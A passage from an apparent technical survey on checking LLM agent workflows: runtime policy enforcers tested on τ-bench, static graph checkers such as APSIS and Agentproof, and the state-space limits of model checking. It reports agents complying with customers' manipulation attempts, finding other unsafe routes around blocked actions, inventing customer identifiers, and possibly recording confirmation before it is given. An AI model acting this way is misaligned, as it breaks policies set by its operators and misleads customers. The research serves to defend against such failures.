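If Agent-C refuses a call and has access to the model's token probabilities, it can go back to the start of the call, or of a single argument, and generate a different one. Without that access, it prompts the model again. After a set number of failures, it gives the model an error message. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run has followed the rules so far, it will still follow them after any call Agent-C allows. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data.

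Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline. With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in every task. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 93% of the retail tasks and 70% of the airline tasks. In retail tasks where the simulated customer tried to make Claude break the rules, it carried out the harmful request 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. Agent-C's checks made tasks take 44% longer with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model.

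The perfect score covers the order of the calls and the values in them, but not whether the customer agreed. For rules that require the customer's confirmation, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records it. A model that called this tool before the customer agreed would still satisfy the rule. An approval page outside the agent's control doesn't have this weakness.

Blocking also can't make an agent do something it has left undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) cites a classical result that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties. Monitors that can also hold an action back and release it later can enforce more. *MENTOR* includes duties that the agent must fulfil before it finishes, and treats the task as a game between the agent and its environment on a finite graph. It uses a language model to interpret the task and some of the tools'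 outputs, so its guarantee depends on those interpretations being right.

### The cost of blocking

In the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. They attribute this to the agents finding other unsafe routes, but caution that the finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

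*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, on τ-bench. Some agents acted without any check. Others had a verifier, the same language model with a different prompt, and could revise calls it rejected.

Blocking did not cause the low rate of safe success. Agents safely completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks without a verifier, depending on the model and the type of task, and between 0% and 4.7% with a verifier that knew the policy. Rejections also did not seem to ruin many runs. In the designs with a verifier, runs with a rejected call and no other error reached the right final result 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no rejections or errors. Most of these successful runs broke the policy.

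The 94% figure is the highest interception rate, from one model on the retail tasks. The paper also reports that 93.7% of the same model's retail runs contained made-up data such as customer or order numbers, which is hard to reconcile with that rate. The verifier and the later audit may have counted different things as violations. In one run without a verifier, the simulated customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test environment accepted it. Sah and colleagues recommend an ordinary program that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result.

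With their verifier, agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Whether blocking reduces the number of completed tasks seems to depend on the blocking method. Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against a written policy. The table gives the share of τ-bench retail tasks that agents completed without breaking the rules. The two studies used different simulated customers and audits, so figures are directly comparable only within each row.

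| Study | What checks each call | Agent's model | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | language model | GLM-4-9B | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Sah and colleagues | language model | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Kamath and colleagues | language model (DynaGuard) | Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 9.6% |
| Kamath and colleagues | solver (Agent-C) | Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Kamath and colleagues | solver (Agent-C) | GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% |
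| Kamath and colleagues | solver (Agent-C) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% |

DynaGuard did less harm on the airline tasks, where it left Qwen3-32B's result almost unchanged and improved the results of two smaller models. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guardrails for agents that operate a computer. The best guardrail reduced unsafe completions from 37.8% to 33.3%, a difference of two tasks out of 45, and did not change the number of tasks completed safely.

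An exact check can increase task success by blocking wrong actions that could make the task impossible to finish. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports this effect with small Python checks on a call's arguments and the database. Giving the agent a way forward after blocking a call also helps. A system by He and colleagues shows the agent the remaining steps of its verified plan. They report 1.7 times the average task success of the best alternatives, with no rule violations in 207 tasks. The system in *LEANGUARD* (2026) can repair a refused call itself and prove that the repaired version is allowed.

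The agents that Sah and colleagues tested chose their own next call, so after a rejection they had to work out what to do instead. In the refund controller, the model cannot propose a payment from Plan, because Plan leads only to AwaitConfirm. The study therefore provides little evidence about the downsides of enforcing a fixed order of steps. Its finding about made-up identifiers still applies, because a model can put an invented account number into a refund at the correct step.

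A controller that checks such values needs a transition for failed checks. If the payment service rejects a refund because the account doesn't match the order, and Execute leads only to Verify, the run may repeatedly go through Retry to AwaitConfirm with the same wrong account number. A transition from Execute back to Plan would let the model correct the number, and the new draft would still need approval before the controller could pay the refund.

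## What graph checks have found in agent workflows

Two studies from 2026 tested graph checks on agent workflows. Xavier and colleagues ran Agentproof on 18 small workflows they had written themselves. Chen and colleagues ran APSIS on 135 workflows with bugs developers had reported, and then on live projects, where it found 36 new bugs.

### Agentproof on 18 workflows

Agentproof's six structural checks test whether:

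- every ending is reachable from the start
- every reachable step has a path to an ending
- every step that is not an ending has a transition out
- every transition out of a router has a condition
- the graph contains a human step
- every tool step names its tools

None of these would report an unreachable confirmation state in a workflow whose endings are all still reachable.

Six of the 18 workflows used LangGraph, and four each used CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. Xavier and colleagues modelled them on common patterns and known mistakes. Five had structural defects: two dead ends, an unreachable ending, a router with unconditional transitions and a tool step that named no tools. In one, an email assistant drafted replies to normal-priority messages but had no transition from the drafting step to the sending step. In another, brainstorming agents took turns forever.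 Ten of the 18 workflows had no human step.

The resulting rates, 27% and 55%, don't measure how common these faults are, because the researchers decided how many faulty workflows to write. If they had broken nine workflows instead of five, the first rate would have been 50%. They acknowledge this limit, but also claim, as one of their contributions, to show that such defects are common. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues repeat both percentages in a sentence about "18 workflows", which a reader could easily mistake for a finding about agents in use.

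The second rate also depends on the policy, because the test required a human step in every workflow, even where the risk was low. Xavier and colleagues report one false alarm for this check and a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 75%, excluding cases they considered arguable. That implies three clear faults and six arguable cases.

Xavier and colleagues checked ten random runs of each workflow against 15 ordering policies, then searched the workflow graphs for paths that broke the same policies. The search found the violations that appeared in the runs and one that the runs had missed, an email draft with no human review after it. Better-aimed tests could narrow this gap. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) use the graph to list what the tests must exercise, such as each tool permission and each handover between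 agents. They listed 403 items across ten workflows.

Agentproof took about 105 milliseconds to check an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, and 4 milliseconds to check one with 1,000. The time grew faster than the graph because two of the checks scan the edges inefficiently, but this hardly matters for small workflows like the 18 in the benchmark.

Extracting an accurate graph is probably harder than searching it. Agentproof's extractors found every node and edge in 27 tests, but those tests used simulated framework objects. Wang and colleagues tried two other extraction tools on 60 real projects. One failed on 29, and the two tools recovered medians of 2.5 and 4 nodes per project, compared with 17 for AgentFlow. AgentFlow's count is higher partly because it includes items such as stored memory and approval policies.

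### Where the 783 bugs came from

Chen and colleagues drew their 783 workflow bugs from 861 reports on the issue trackers of 13 frameworks. They included a bug only if it came from how the workflow was put together and a program could detect the difference between the faulty and fixed versions without running them. They excluded problems with configuration, the environment or the quality of the model's output.

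About a quarter of the bugs were structural, meaning they were visible in the graph's shape. The rest were behavioural, meaning they depended on how the framework runs the steps and combines their data. Among the frameworks with separate figures, the structural share ranged from 16% for Microsoft's Agent Framework to 49% for Haystack.

All 783 selected bugs are ones that a static checker could in principle detect, so none of the later figures measure what share of all agent failures such a checker would prevent.

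Issue trackers also give a skewed picture of developers' mistakes. A developer who forgets a transition will often notice that the run stops, add the transition and never file a report. A skipped approval may go unreported because nothing appears to go wrong. Structural faults may therefore be more common in new code than in the trackers.

Bug studies are useful for different questions depending on what they sample. In *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026) study 409 fixed bugs in frameworks' own code, which they distinguish from mistakes in the applications built on those frameworks. One category of symptom is steps running in an unexpected order, which can happen even if the developer's graph is correct. *When Agents Fail* (2026) starts with Stack Overflow questions, which developers post while still building an agent, and uses GitHub to confirm that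 the same bugs occur there.

### How APSIS represents a workflow

APSIS translates workflows from six frameworks into a common format, called an intermediate representation, so that one set of rules works for all of them. It reads the workflow object that the framework has built, without running it. The format has five parts:

- *V*, the set of steps
- *E*, the connections between steps, each with a type that shows, for example, whether it carries data, passes control or depends on a condition
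- Σ, the channels, which are named places where steps store shared data, each with a rule for combining writes made at the same time
- κ, which gives the kind of each step, such as agent, tool, router or human
- λ, which attaches labels to steps and connections, such as which inputs are mandatory and what role an agent has

APSIS also records the framework's execution model, which determines when a step runs. Depending on the framework, the same arrow may start the next step directly or only deliver one of several inputs that the step is waiting for.

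Each of APSIS's twelve rules is a list of conditions, and APSIS reports a fault wherever all of them are true. The main rule for starved steps, which can never start, is:

*fire*(*s*) ⇐ *mandatory*(*s*), *connOnly*(*s*), ¬*fed*(*s*)

It reports a step's input if the step needs that input, only a connection from another step can supply it, and no connection does. Suppose the refund controller runs in a framework that starts a step only after all its inputs have arrived. Execute needs an amount and an account number from earlier steps. Plan supplies the amount, but nothing supplies the account number, so Execute never starts. A forward search would still list Execute as reachable, because AwaitConfirm has a transition to it.

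The starved-step rule has other versions, including the one for joins that can never receive all their branches and one for steps that start too early because all their inputs have default values. If Execute were built this way, it might pay a default amount before anyone had approved a refund.

The rule for runaway loops is:

*fire*(*C*) ⇐ *scc*(*C*), (|*C*| > 1 or *C* has a transition to itself), ¬*bounded*(*C*)

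Here *C* is a strongly connected component, such as the trap between Pending and Poll. The middle condition excludes single steps that don't repeat. *Bounded* means the loop has a suitable exit, which the trap lacks.

In the original controller, Plan, AwaitConfirm, Execute, Verify and Retry form a single component, with transitions out to Done and Cancelled. The kind of exit a loop needs depends on the framework. The controller would pass in a framework that starts steps when their data arrives, because a connection out of the loop is enough. In a visual workflow builder, it would fail unless the loop contained the builder's own loop node.

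### Faults that the arrows don't show

The behavioural bugs include lost writes, mismatched data and inputs that never arrive. To find them, a checker needs information about the steps and their data as well as the transitions.

An example workflow in NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit split a batch of work among parallel steps, each of which wrote its summary to a shared list. The list had no rule for combining the writes, so when two steps finished together, one summary could overwrite the other or the run could crash. Small batches worked because their steps never wrote at the same time. The fix added a combining rule but left the arrows between steps unchanged, so a graph search would give the same result before and after.

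APSIS finds this bug by looking for two concurrent steps that write to the same channel, if that channel keeps only the last value. It treats two steps as concurrent if neither can reach the other. Taken literally, this definition can cause false alarms. Done and Cancelled can't reach each other, so the rule would report a collision if both wrote the refund's outcome to the same channel, even though no run visits both. The definition can also miss collisions inside a loop, where two parallel steps can each reach the other on the next pass.

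Mismatched data types can disable a safeguard. In one report about Microsoft's Agent Framework, a step that checked for attempts to manipulate the model sent its decision onwards, but no later step accepted data of that type. The diagram still has an arrow for the decision, so a checker needs the type of each output and input to detect the problem.

The table shows the share of bugs in each category that APSIS found in the 135 faulty workflows, first with only its structural rules and then with all its rules.

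| Kind of bug | What the checker may need besides the arrows | Structural rules | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | Which inputs are mandatory, how joins work, what limits a loop | 24% | 81% |
| Mismatched data | The types of inputs and outputs | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong routes | Every name a router can return | 64% | 88% |
| Corrupted shared data | Who reads and writes it, and how writes combine | 31% | 81% |
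| Unconnected inner workflows | The inputs the inner workflow requires | 77% | 85% |
| Roles and human pauses | Each step's role and tools, and the order of pauses | 78% | 89% |

The first row is the most surprising because reachability analysis is meant to find stalled and runaway workflows, yet the structural rules found only a quarter of them. Most of the reported cases depended on how the framework starts and stops steps. Other projects also combine the two kinds of information. The basic layer of *Lean4Agent* (2026), a library for proving facts about agent workflows, checks both reachability and whether reads and writes are consistent.

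### Results on 135 faulty workflows

Each of the 135 test cases paired a faulty workflow with the same workflow after a fix that its maintainers had accepted. APSIS flagged 113 of the faulty versions and wrongly flagged 11 of the fixed ones, for a precision of 91% and a recall (the share of faults found) of 84%. It took a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow.

| Checker | Faulty versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
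|---|---|---|
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |
| CodeQL, a general code analyser | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL extended to read workflow graphs | 17% | 6% |
| The frameworks' own validators | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 88% | 67% |

APSIS found 50% of the faults using only its structural rules. That overstates what a search of the graph's arrows can do, because these rules also use data types and router targets. The extended version of CodeQL found 17%, and is a closer comparison because it found only faults in the graph's shape. Chen and colleagues did not test Agentproof on the same workflows, so APSIS and Agentproof can't be compared directly.

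The 91% precision depends on half the workflows being faulty. If a company had 1,000 workflows and 50 contained a bug of this kind, then at the same detection and false-alarm rates APSIS would flag about 42 of the faulty workflows and 77 of the others. Only about a third of its alarms would be correct. That may still be acceptable for a check that runs in under a second and identifies the faulty step.

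Recall could also be lower on other bugs. Chen and colleagues kept only bugs that had an accepted fix and could be reproduced in a small workflow. They based the categories behind their rules on 31 of the collected reports and do not say whether the benchmark includes any of them. They also counted any alarm on a faulty workflow as a detection, even if it concerned a different kind of fault.

### Language models as judges

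Chen and colleagues gave each of the three language models the source code of one workflow at a time, without comments. In the prompt, they described six areas where bugs occur and asked the model to report whether the workflow had a bug in each, and where. The models had no tools and could not look up the original report.

The models flagged most of the faulty workflows, but also between 49% and 67% of the fixed ones. A judge that flagged 60% of workflows at random would catch about 60% of the faulty ones, so high recall alone doesn't show that a judge can tell faulty workflows from fixed ones. GPT-5.5 flagged faulty versions 26 percentage points more often than fixed ones, compared with 76 points for APSIS. The models' recall fell to between 39% and 44% when a detection counted only if the model also named the right category.

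The test was somewhat hard on the models because it asked six questions about each workflow, which gave them six chances to raise a false alarm. Some of those alarms may also have been correct, since a fixed version could contain a second, unreported bug, though this is less likely in a small workflow. Newer models may do better, especially if they can run the code.

### Bugs in live projects

Chen and colleagues also ran APSIS on more than 40 active open-source projects and found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 of them. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. This is good evidence that the rules find faults that developers care about. The researchers do not report how many alarms were false, so developers can't tell from these results how many to expect.

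Three of the bugs show how far plain reachability would have got.

In NVIDIA's toolkit, a final step had no transition to the end. This is an ordinary dead end, so either a scan for steps without a way out or a backward search would have found it.

In a project called DATAGEN, no run could reach the loop limit. A forward search would have reported this if the limit was a separate step with no transition into it. If the limit was a condition inside another step, the search would also have had to track the number of loops.

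**In a Microsoft Agent Framework workflow, the last revision of an answer went out without review.** The forward and backward searches would have missed this if every step was reachable and able to finish. Deleting the reviewer from the graph might not have revealed the fault either, because earlier drafts had probably passed through the reviewer. A monitor like the one for payments would have caught it, if the monitor returned to "unreviewed" after each revision and reported any unreviewed answer that left the workflow.

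About half of the 36 bugs involved corrupted shared data, and only five were stalled or runaway workflows. Two of the shared-data bugs affected human decisions. In OctoBot, runs stored their identifiers in the same place, so a person's approval could resume the wrong run. In LlamaIndex, parallel branches stored people's responses under the same name, so the responses could collide. A search of either control graph would show the approval step in the right place.

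Three others were routers that could return a name missing from their own list of targets. One was in LangChain's standard function for creating an agent, which crashed when every pending tool call already had a result. A graph built from the list of targets would omit the missing transition and look correct. APSIS found the bug by comparing the list with the names the router could return.

### Unbounded loops in 6,549 projects

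In a third study, *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked a much larger sample for one kind of fault. Their program, IAL-Scan, looks for loops in which an agent can keep calling a model or tool, or keep adding to its stored data, without an effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 open-source Python projects, leaving out tutorials and isolated examples.

IAL-Scan finds strongly connected components, as APSIS does, and then checks whether a limit covers the whole loop. For example, a cap on the number of turns in one agent call doesn't limit an outer loop that keeps making new calls. This search produced 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 then discarded those that looked harmless, leaving 74. The researchers confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects.

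That is 0.7% of the projects, which is much closer to a real rate of occurrence than Agentproof's figures. The figure is probably too low, because the researchers confirmed seven more faults among the alarms from two other methods, and GPT-5.5 may have discarded other faults.

One of the confirmed loops was in an NVIDIA customer-service assistant. When the model returned an empty answer, the program added a message asking for a real one and tried again, with no limit on attempts. A backward search would not report this loop, because a usable answer ends it. Hou and colleagues list a missing exit as a cause of only 23 of the 68 faults. Most of the others presumably had a way out that depended on a model or tool. The six false alarms were all loops with a real limit that IAL-Scan missed, such as a framework's default setting.

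Hou and colleagues also asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find such loops without IAL-Scan. It raised 140 alarms and found 50 of the 68 faults. The comparison favours IAL-Scan because the list of 68 came from its own alarms, but Codex also used over thirty times as many tokens.

Filtering a graph search's results with a language model worked better, but the model was less consistent than the search. The search produced the same 340 candidates in all three runs, while GPT-5.5 kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed faults. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept only 41. A gate that blocks unsafe changes should therefore use a model to rank its alarms rather than dismiss them.

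## How state counts grow and where exhaustive search stops

Many of the faults in agent projects depended on a variable, such as a loop counter, so a search can find them only if it covers full states. When a developer has listed every state and transition in a graph, searching it is quick because the time grows only in proportion to the length of the list. But a program with variables defines its graph without listing it, and a few lines of code can define billions of full states.

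### Counting full states

The number of full states is at most the product of the numbers of values each variable can take, counting the control state as a variable. For *n* identical controllers running side by side, the limit is that product raised to the power *n*.

Suppose the refund controller keeps track of four things besides its control state: the number of retries (0 to 3), whether the run has an unused approval, whether the amount is small, medium or large, and whether the connection to the payment service works. The limit for one controller is then:

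8 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 384

Three such controllers have up to 56.6 million combined states, and five have up to 8.3 trillion.

The number of reachable states is usually far smaller, because the variables depend on one another. The refund controller holds an unused approval only in Execute, so the control state determines whether there is one. The retry count is always 0 at Intake and at least 1 at Retry, which leaves 28 of the 32 combinations of control state and count. If the amount is fixed from the start and the connection can fail or recover at any time, each of the 28 can occur with all six combinations of amount and connection. One controller can therefore reach 168 of the 384 full states.

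If the controllers don't affect one another, any reachable state of one can occur together with any reachable state of the others. Three controllers with 168 reachable states each can then reach 168³ combinations, or 4.7 million, and five can reach 134 billion. When controllers wait for one another, they can't reach some combinations. The two controllers that shared locks, for example, could reach only 13 of their 16 pairs.

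Estimating the state count for several controllers from one controller running alone is risky. In *State Space Explosion*, Kuppe (2018) reports that a model of a lock that makes processes queue had 7 states with one process, about 10,000 with two, about 36 million with three and more than 12 billion with four. Raising the single-process count to the fourth power gives an estimate of only 2,401 states for four processes. The estimate is probably so low because a process running alone never has to queue, so most of its states appear only when others are running.

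### Worst-case complexity

The two kinds of graph also differ in difficulty in complexity theory. Reachability is NL-complete for a graph that is written out, which means it is one of the hardest problems in the class NL. An algorithm can solve any problem in NL by guessing each step correctly while storing very little. For reachability, it stores only the current state and the number of steps taken. Every problem in NL still has a fast algorithm, and breadth-first search is one for reachability.

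For finite systems described by variables or parallel parts, reachability is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the description, however long it takes. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, show that reachability is in PSPACE for safe Petri nets, in which each place holds at most one token. A net with *p* places has at most 2<sup>*p*</sup> arrangements of tokens. A guessing algorithm stores the current arrangement and a step counter, each about *p* bits long. It gives up after 2<sup>*p*</sup> − 1 steps, since a shortest path never repeats an arrangement. A general theorem then turns the guessing algorithm into an ordinary one that also uses polynomial memory.

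That ordinary algorithm saves memory by recomputing the same results, which makes it too slow to use. Practical checkers instead store every state they find, so they often run out of memory before they run out of time. No known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

Keeping the number of controllers small is not enough to make the analysis tractable. *Parameterized complexity results for 1-safe Petri nets* (2011) cites a proof of this for synchronized processes.

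Soundness can be even harder to check, because places in a general workflow net can hold many tokens. In *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets*, Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt (2022) proved that checking classical soundness, defined by van der Aalst's three conditions, is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the net. Checking generalised soundness is only PSPACE-complete, even though it requires a workflow to finish properly for any number of cases started together.

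The large class of workflows that van der Aalst could check in polynomial time consists of free-choice nets. In these, any two transitions share either all of their input places or none, so a choice between them never depends on what another branch is doing. The refund controller is free-choice because each of its transitions has a single input place. The two controllers that take locks are not free-choice, because their transitions share the record lock as an input place but each also needs its own controller to be at the right step. Sharing resources can therefore make a workflow fall outside the free-choice class.

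Real workflows rarely come near the worst case. In *Instantaneous, Comprehensible, and Fixable Soundness Checking of Realistic BPMN Models*, Kräuter, Stünkel and colleagues (2024) checked eight realistic process diagrams with between 39 and 5,356 states. Each check took 10 milliseconds or less. Fahland and colleagues examined 735 industrial models, of which only 3% had more than 1,000 states.

### Leaving out values and limiting counts

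The simplest way to shrink a search is to leave out variables that don't affect the result. If no guard and no rule being checked depends on the amount, removing it cuts the refund controller from 168 full states to 56. The connection can also be removed, leaving 28, because the graph already allows a payment to succeed or fail at Verify.

The connection needs more care because a guard might depend on it. If the real controller refuses to enter Execute while the connection is down, leaving out the connection can cause false alarms and missed deadlocks, just as ignoring any other guard can.

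A model can often group values into a few classes. If refunds of up to $20 need no approval, the model has to distinguish them from larger refunds, but it can put all larger refunds in one class.

TLC, the model checker for the specification language TLA+, can ignore chosen variables when it compares states, using a feature called a view. Kuppe warns that this works only for auxiliary variables, which don't affect what happens next. If a developer hid the retry count this way, TLC would treat a state with no retries left as one it had already explored, and could miss the deadlock at Verify.

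Limits on counters and queues also shrink the search. With a limit of *N* retries, the refund controller has 7(*N* + 1) reachable combinations of control state and count. If the real limit is 100, there are 707 combinations. A team could instead check a model with a limit of 3, which has only 28, but would miss any fault that first appears on the tenth retry.

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits queues more safely. A language model writes a protocol for several cooperating agents, and TLC checks it. Each message channel can hold three messages by default, and TLC reports any run that would exceed the limit as a violation instead of silently leaving it out.

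Simplifying a model until the search finishes can reduce the benefit of checking it, though. Xia and colleagues needed 29 rounds of repairs, five of them because searches ran out of time. They fixed these five by lowering queue limits or simplifying retries in the model, but the agents' simulated tasks kept the original retries. In a later comparison on such tasks, the checked protocols showed less benefit than those repaired for deadlocks, and for one task they showed none.

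### Interchangeable controllers and independent steps

If three refund controllers are identical, it makes no difference which one is waiting at AwaitConfirm and which two are at Plan. Symmetry reduction explores only one of any set of arrangements that differ solely in this way, which leaves 28 × 29 × 30 / 6 = 4,060 combinations for three controllers with 28 states each.

| What the search covers | Three controllers | Five controllers |
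|---|---|---|
| All combinations of values | 56.6 million | 8.3 trillion |
| Reachable full states | 4.7 million | 134 billion |
| The same without amount and connection | 21,952 | 17.2 million |
| Controllers also treated as interchangeable | 4,060 | 201,376 |

For *n* controllers, symmetry reduction can cut the number of states by a factor approaching *n*!, which is 6 for three controllers and 120 for five. It works only if the controllers and the rule being checked treat every controller alike, so it can't be used if one has priority over the others. TLC doesn't support symmetry when it checks liveness. It also has to try rearrangements of each state to recognise equivalent ones, which Kuppe warns can make a search slower overall.

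Partial-order reduction avoids exploring every ordering of steps when the order makes no difference. Kräuter and colleagues generated workflows with parallel branches of one task each. With 20 branches, there were 1,048,579 states, nearly all of them combinations of finished and unfinished tasks, and the check took 8.8 seconds. If the tasks are independent, running them in one fixed order reaches the same final state and passes through only 21 of those combinations.

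The method must not skip any combination that matters to the rule being checked. A checker looking for two refunds being paid at the same moment can't fix the order of the payments, but it can still fix the order in which two controllers read separate requests. According to Kräuter and colleagues, the technique let Fahland and colleagues check industrial models that had been too large before. How much it helps depends heavily on the model. In *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (2026), Groote and de Vink describe a variant in their own toolset, mCRL2, that can shrink a search exponentially but rarely applies.

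### Searching sets of states at once

Symbolic search handles whole sets of states instead of one state at a time. It often stores a set as a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about a state's bits. The answers determine whether the state belongs to the set. The diagram stores identical parts only once.

The search starts with the set containing only the initial state. In each round it computes every state that is one transition away from the current set and adds those states, until the set stops growing. Sølvsten and van de Pol (2025), in *Symbolic Model Checking in External Memory*, find deadlocks with one further operation:

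*deadlocked* = *reachable* \ *Prev*(*reachable*)

*Prev* gives every state with a transition into the set of reachable states, so subtracting it from that set leaves the reachable states with no transition out. These include the workflow's proper end states, which the checker also has to remove.

A diagram can represent all 134 billion reachable states of five independent refund controllers in about 60 kilobytes. One controller's full state fits in nine bits, and a diagram for nine bits has at most 511 question nodes. If the bits of each controller stay together, the diagram for all five is five of these joined end to end, with at most 2,555 nodes. Each node takes about 24 bytes in Sølvsten and van de Pol's program.

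The diagrams built during the search can be much larger than the final one. After ten rounds, for example, the set contains only combinations that the five controllers can reach in a total of ten steps, so the diagram has to represent how each controller's progress limits the others'. Shared locks and queues add more dependencies, and a poor ordering of the bits can make a diagram grow exponentially. The number of states doesn't reliably indicate the size of the diagram, so a developer can't easily predict how much time and memory the search will need.

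Once diagrams outgrow the machine's memory, most programs slow down by several orders of magnitude. Sølvsten and van de Pol's program works efficiently from disk, but is about ten times slower than conventional programs when the diagrams fit in memory.

### Searching to a fixed depth

Another approach looks only for faults within *k* steps of the start. A program writes out *k* copies of the transition rules as one large logical formula:

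*Init*(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ *Bad*(*s*ₖ)

A SAT solver then looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds them, they give the states *s*₀ to *s*ₖ of a witness path from the start to a fault. This can work on models with too many states to store.

A search to a fixed depth can find nothing and still miss a fault beyond that depth. The refund controller deadlocks at Verify when its fourth payment attempt fails. The first attempt takes four transitions to get there, and each of the three retries adds four more, so a search to depth 15 finds nothing and a search to depth 16 finds the deadlock. With a limit of 100 retries, the deadlock would be 404 transitions away. A depth of 27 is enough to cover every state of the 28-state version, because a shortest path never repeats a state, but for large models the depth that guarantees full coverage is usually too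 great to search.

Random simulation gives up the guarantee even for short paths. *TLC simulation mode* (Igor, 2026) compares TLC's random simulation with exhaustive search on three protocols. Simulation quickly covered almost all of one protocol's states, but on the other two, exhaustive search covered much more and was much faster.

### Learning from false alarms

A checker can also start with too little detail and add more only when a false alarm shows that it is needed. This method is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It automates what a developer would do by hand about the false alarm over a fifth payment attempt. The checker tests the witness path against the real guards, finds the guard that blocks it, and adds only the retry count to the model. The new search covers 28 combinations, compared with 168 if the model also included the amount and the connection.

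The number of rounds is hard to predict. If every false alarm requires adding another variable, the checker ends up searching the full model. If some variables have no limit on their values, it may never finish.

### Text, memory and agents created during a run

No search can list everything a language model might write, so the usual solution is to replace the text with the few outcomes that the controller distinguishes. At Verify, the model's answer is reduced to "paid" or "failed", and the search tries both. Xia and colleagues treat language models' decisions this way. If an agent may approve or ask for revisions, TLC explores both branches with every possible order of the other agents' steps, even if one branch is unlikely in practice.

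The list of outcomes has to be complete, just as the graph has to include every transition. If the bank can also reply that a payment is pending, or the model can return an answer the controller can't read, the search needs an outcome for each case.

The number of possible states grows even faster with an agent's memory than with its text. If a model records which of 500 documents an agent has read, that record has 2<sup>500</sup> possible values, or about 10<sup>150</sup>. Kuppe uses a variable of this size as an example and compares its number of values with the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. For most rules, the developer can replace the full record with one or two facts, such as whether the agent has read any text from outside the company. The developer then can't check a rule about one particular document without adding a separate fact for it.

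Some systems create new agents during a run, so the number of agents has no fixed limit. A developer can check the system with at most two or three agents, but this may miss faults that occur only with more. Alternatively, the model can record only whether each control state contains no agents, one agent or several. For the eight control states of the refund controller, this makes at most 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations for any number of agents. The model then no longer tracks individual agents or their retry counts. When an agent leaves a state that contained several, the search must consider both that one agent remains and that several remain, which can cause false alarms.

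Workflows often include a step that cancels all waiting work at once. If waiting work in such a workflow can pile up without limit, no program can decide soundness in every case, under any of the established versions of soundness. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (2025) completes the series of proofs of this result. With a fixed limit on waiting work, the number of states is finite, so a search can in principle determine whether the workflow is sound.

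### How large a search can be

The table gives rough sizes for planning.

| Method | Full states | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Short script | up to about 1 million | a few hundred megabytes |
| Explicit-state model checker, which stores states one by one | about 1 million to 10 billion | a few gigabytes to several hundred, partly on disk |
| Symbolic search | beyond 10 billion if the structure is regular | depends on the diagrams, not the number of states |

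The first limit assumes a script in a language such as Python that uses a few hundred bytes to store each state and its parent. A compiled program is faster. For example, the one by Kräuter and colleagues covered a million states in under nine seconds. TLC checked each TraceFix protocol within a minute, and the largest had 7.7 million states, which is in the lower part of the second range.

In 2026, Groote and de Vink put the limit for storing states one by one at around 10 billion, and their tools generated more than 100,000 states a second. At 100,000 a second, 10 billion states would take about 28 hours. Memory is often the tighter limit. TLC reduces each state to a 64-bit fingerprint, so 4 billion states need at least 32 gigabytes. But a user reported about 320 gigabytes for a search of that size in the discussion *Why same number of TLC distinct states occupy different disk space*. Kuppe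 (2023) replied that TLC also stores a queue, the paths it has taken and data for checking liveness. Once the fingerprints no longer fit in memory, TLC moves some to disk and slows sharply, according to *TLC Model Checker*.

Fingerprints also make the search very slightly less than exhaustive, because two states can have the same fingerprint by chance, and TLC then skips one of them. With 4 billion states, the chance that this happens at least once is about one in three, although a skipped state is unlikely to be on the only path to a fault.

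Faster hardware doesn't change these limits much. *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (2025) cites searches on graphics processors that ran hundreds of times faster than leading tools on ordinary processors. Each additional refund controller multiplies the reachable states by 168, so a speed-up of that size lets a search cover about one more controller in the same time.

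Groote and de Vink report that symbolic search has succeeded on real systems with well over 10<sup>50</sup> equation variables, which correspond roughly to states. The same methods fail on other models with far fewer states because their diagrams grow too large.

A workflow's shape can affect its number of states more than its size does. The longest workflow that Kräuter and colleagues generated had over 4,000 elements but only 2,168 states, because its blocks ran one after another. The workflow with 20 parallel tasks was much smaller but had almost 500 times as many states. The number of agents and channels isn't a reliable predictor either. In Xia and colleagues' benchmark, seven agents that shared locks but sent no messages had 2.1 million states, while a family of tasks with up to seven agents and 20 channels never exceeded 12,000. Messages can add states, but they can also limit them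 by forcing agents to take turns.

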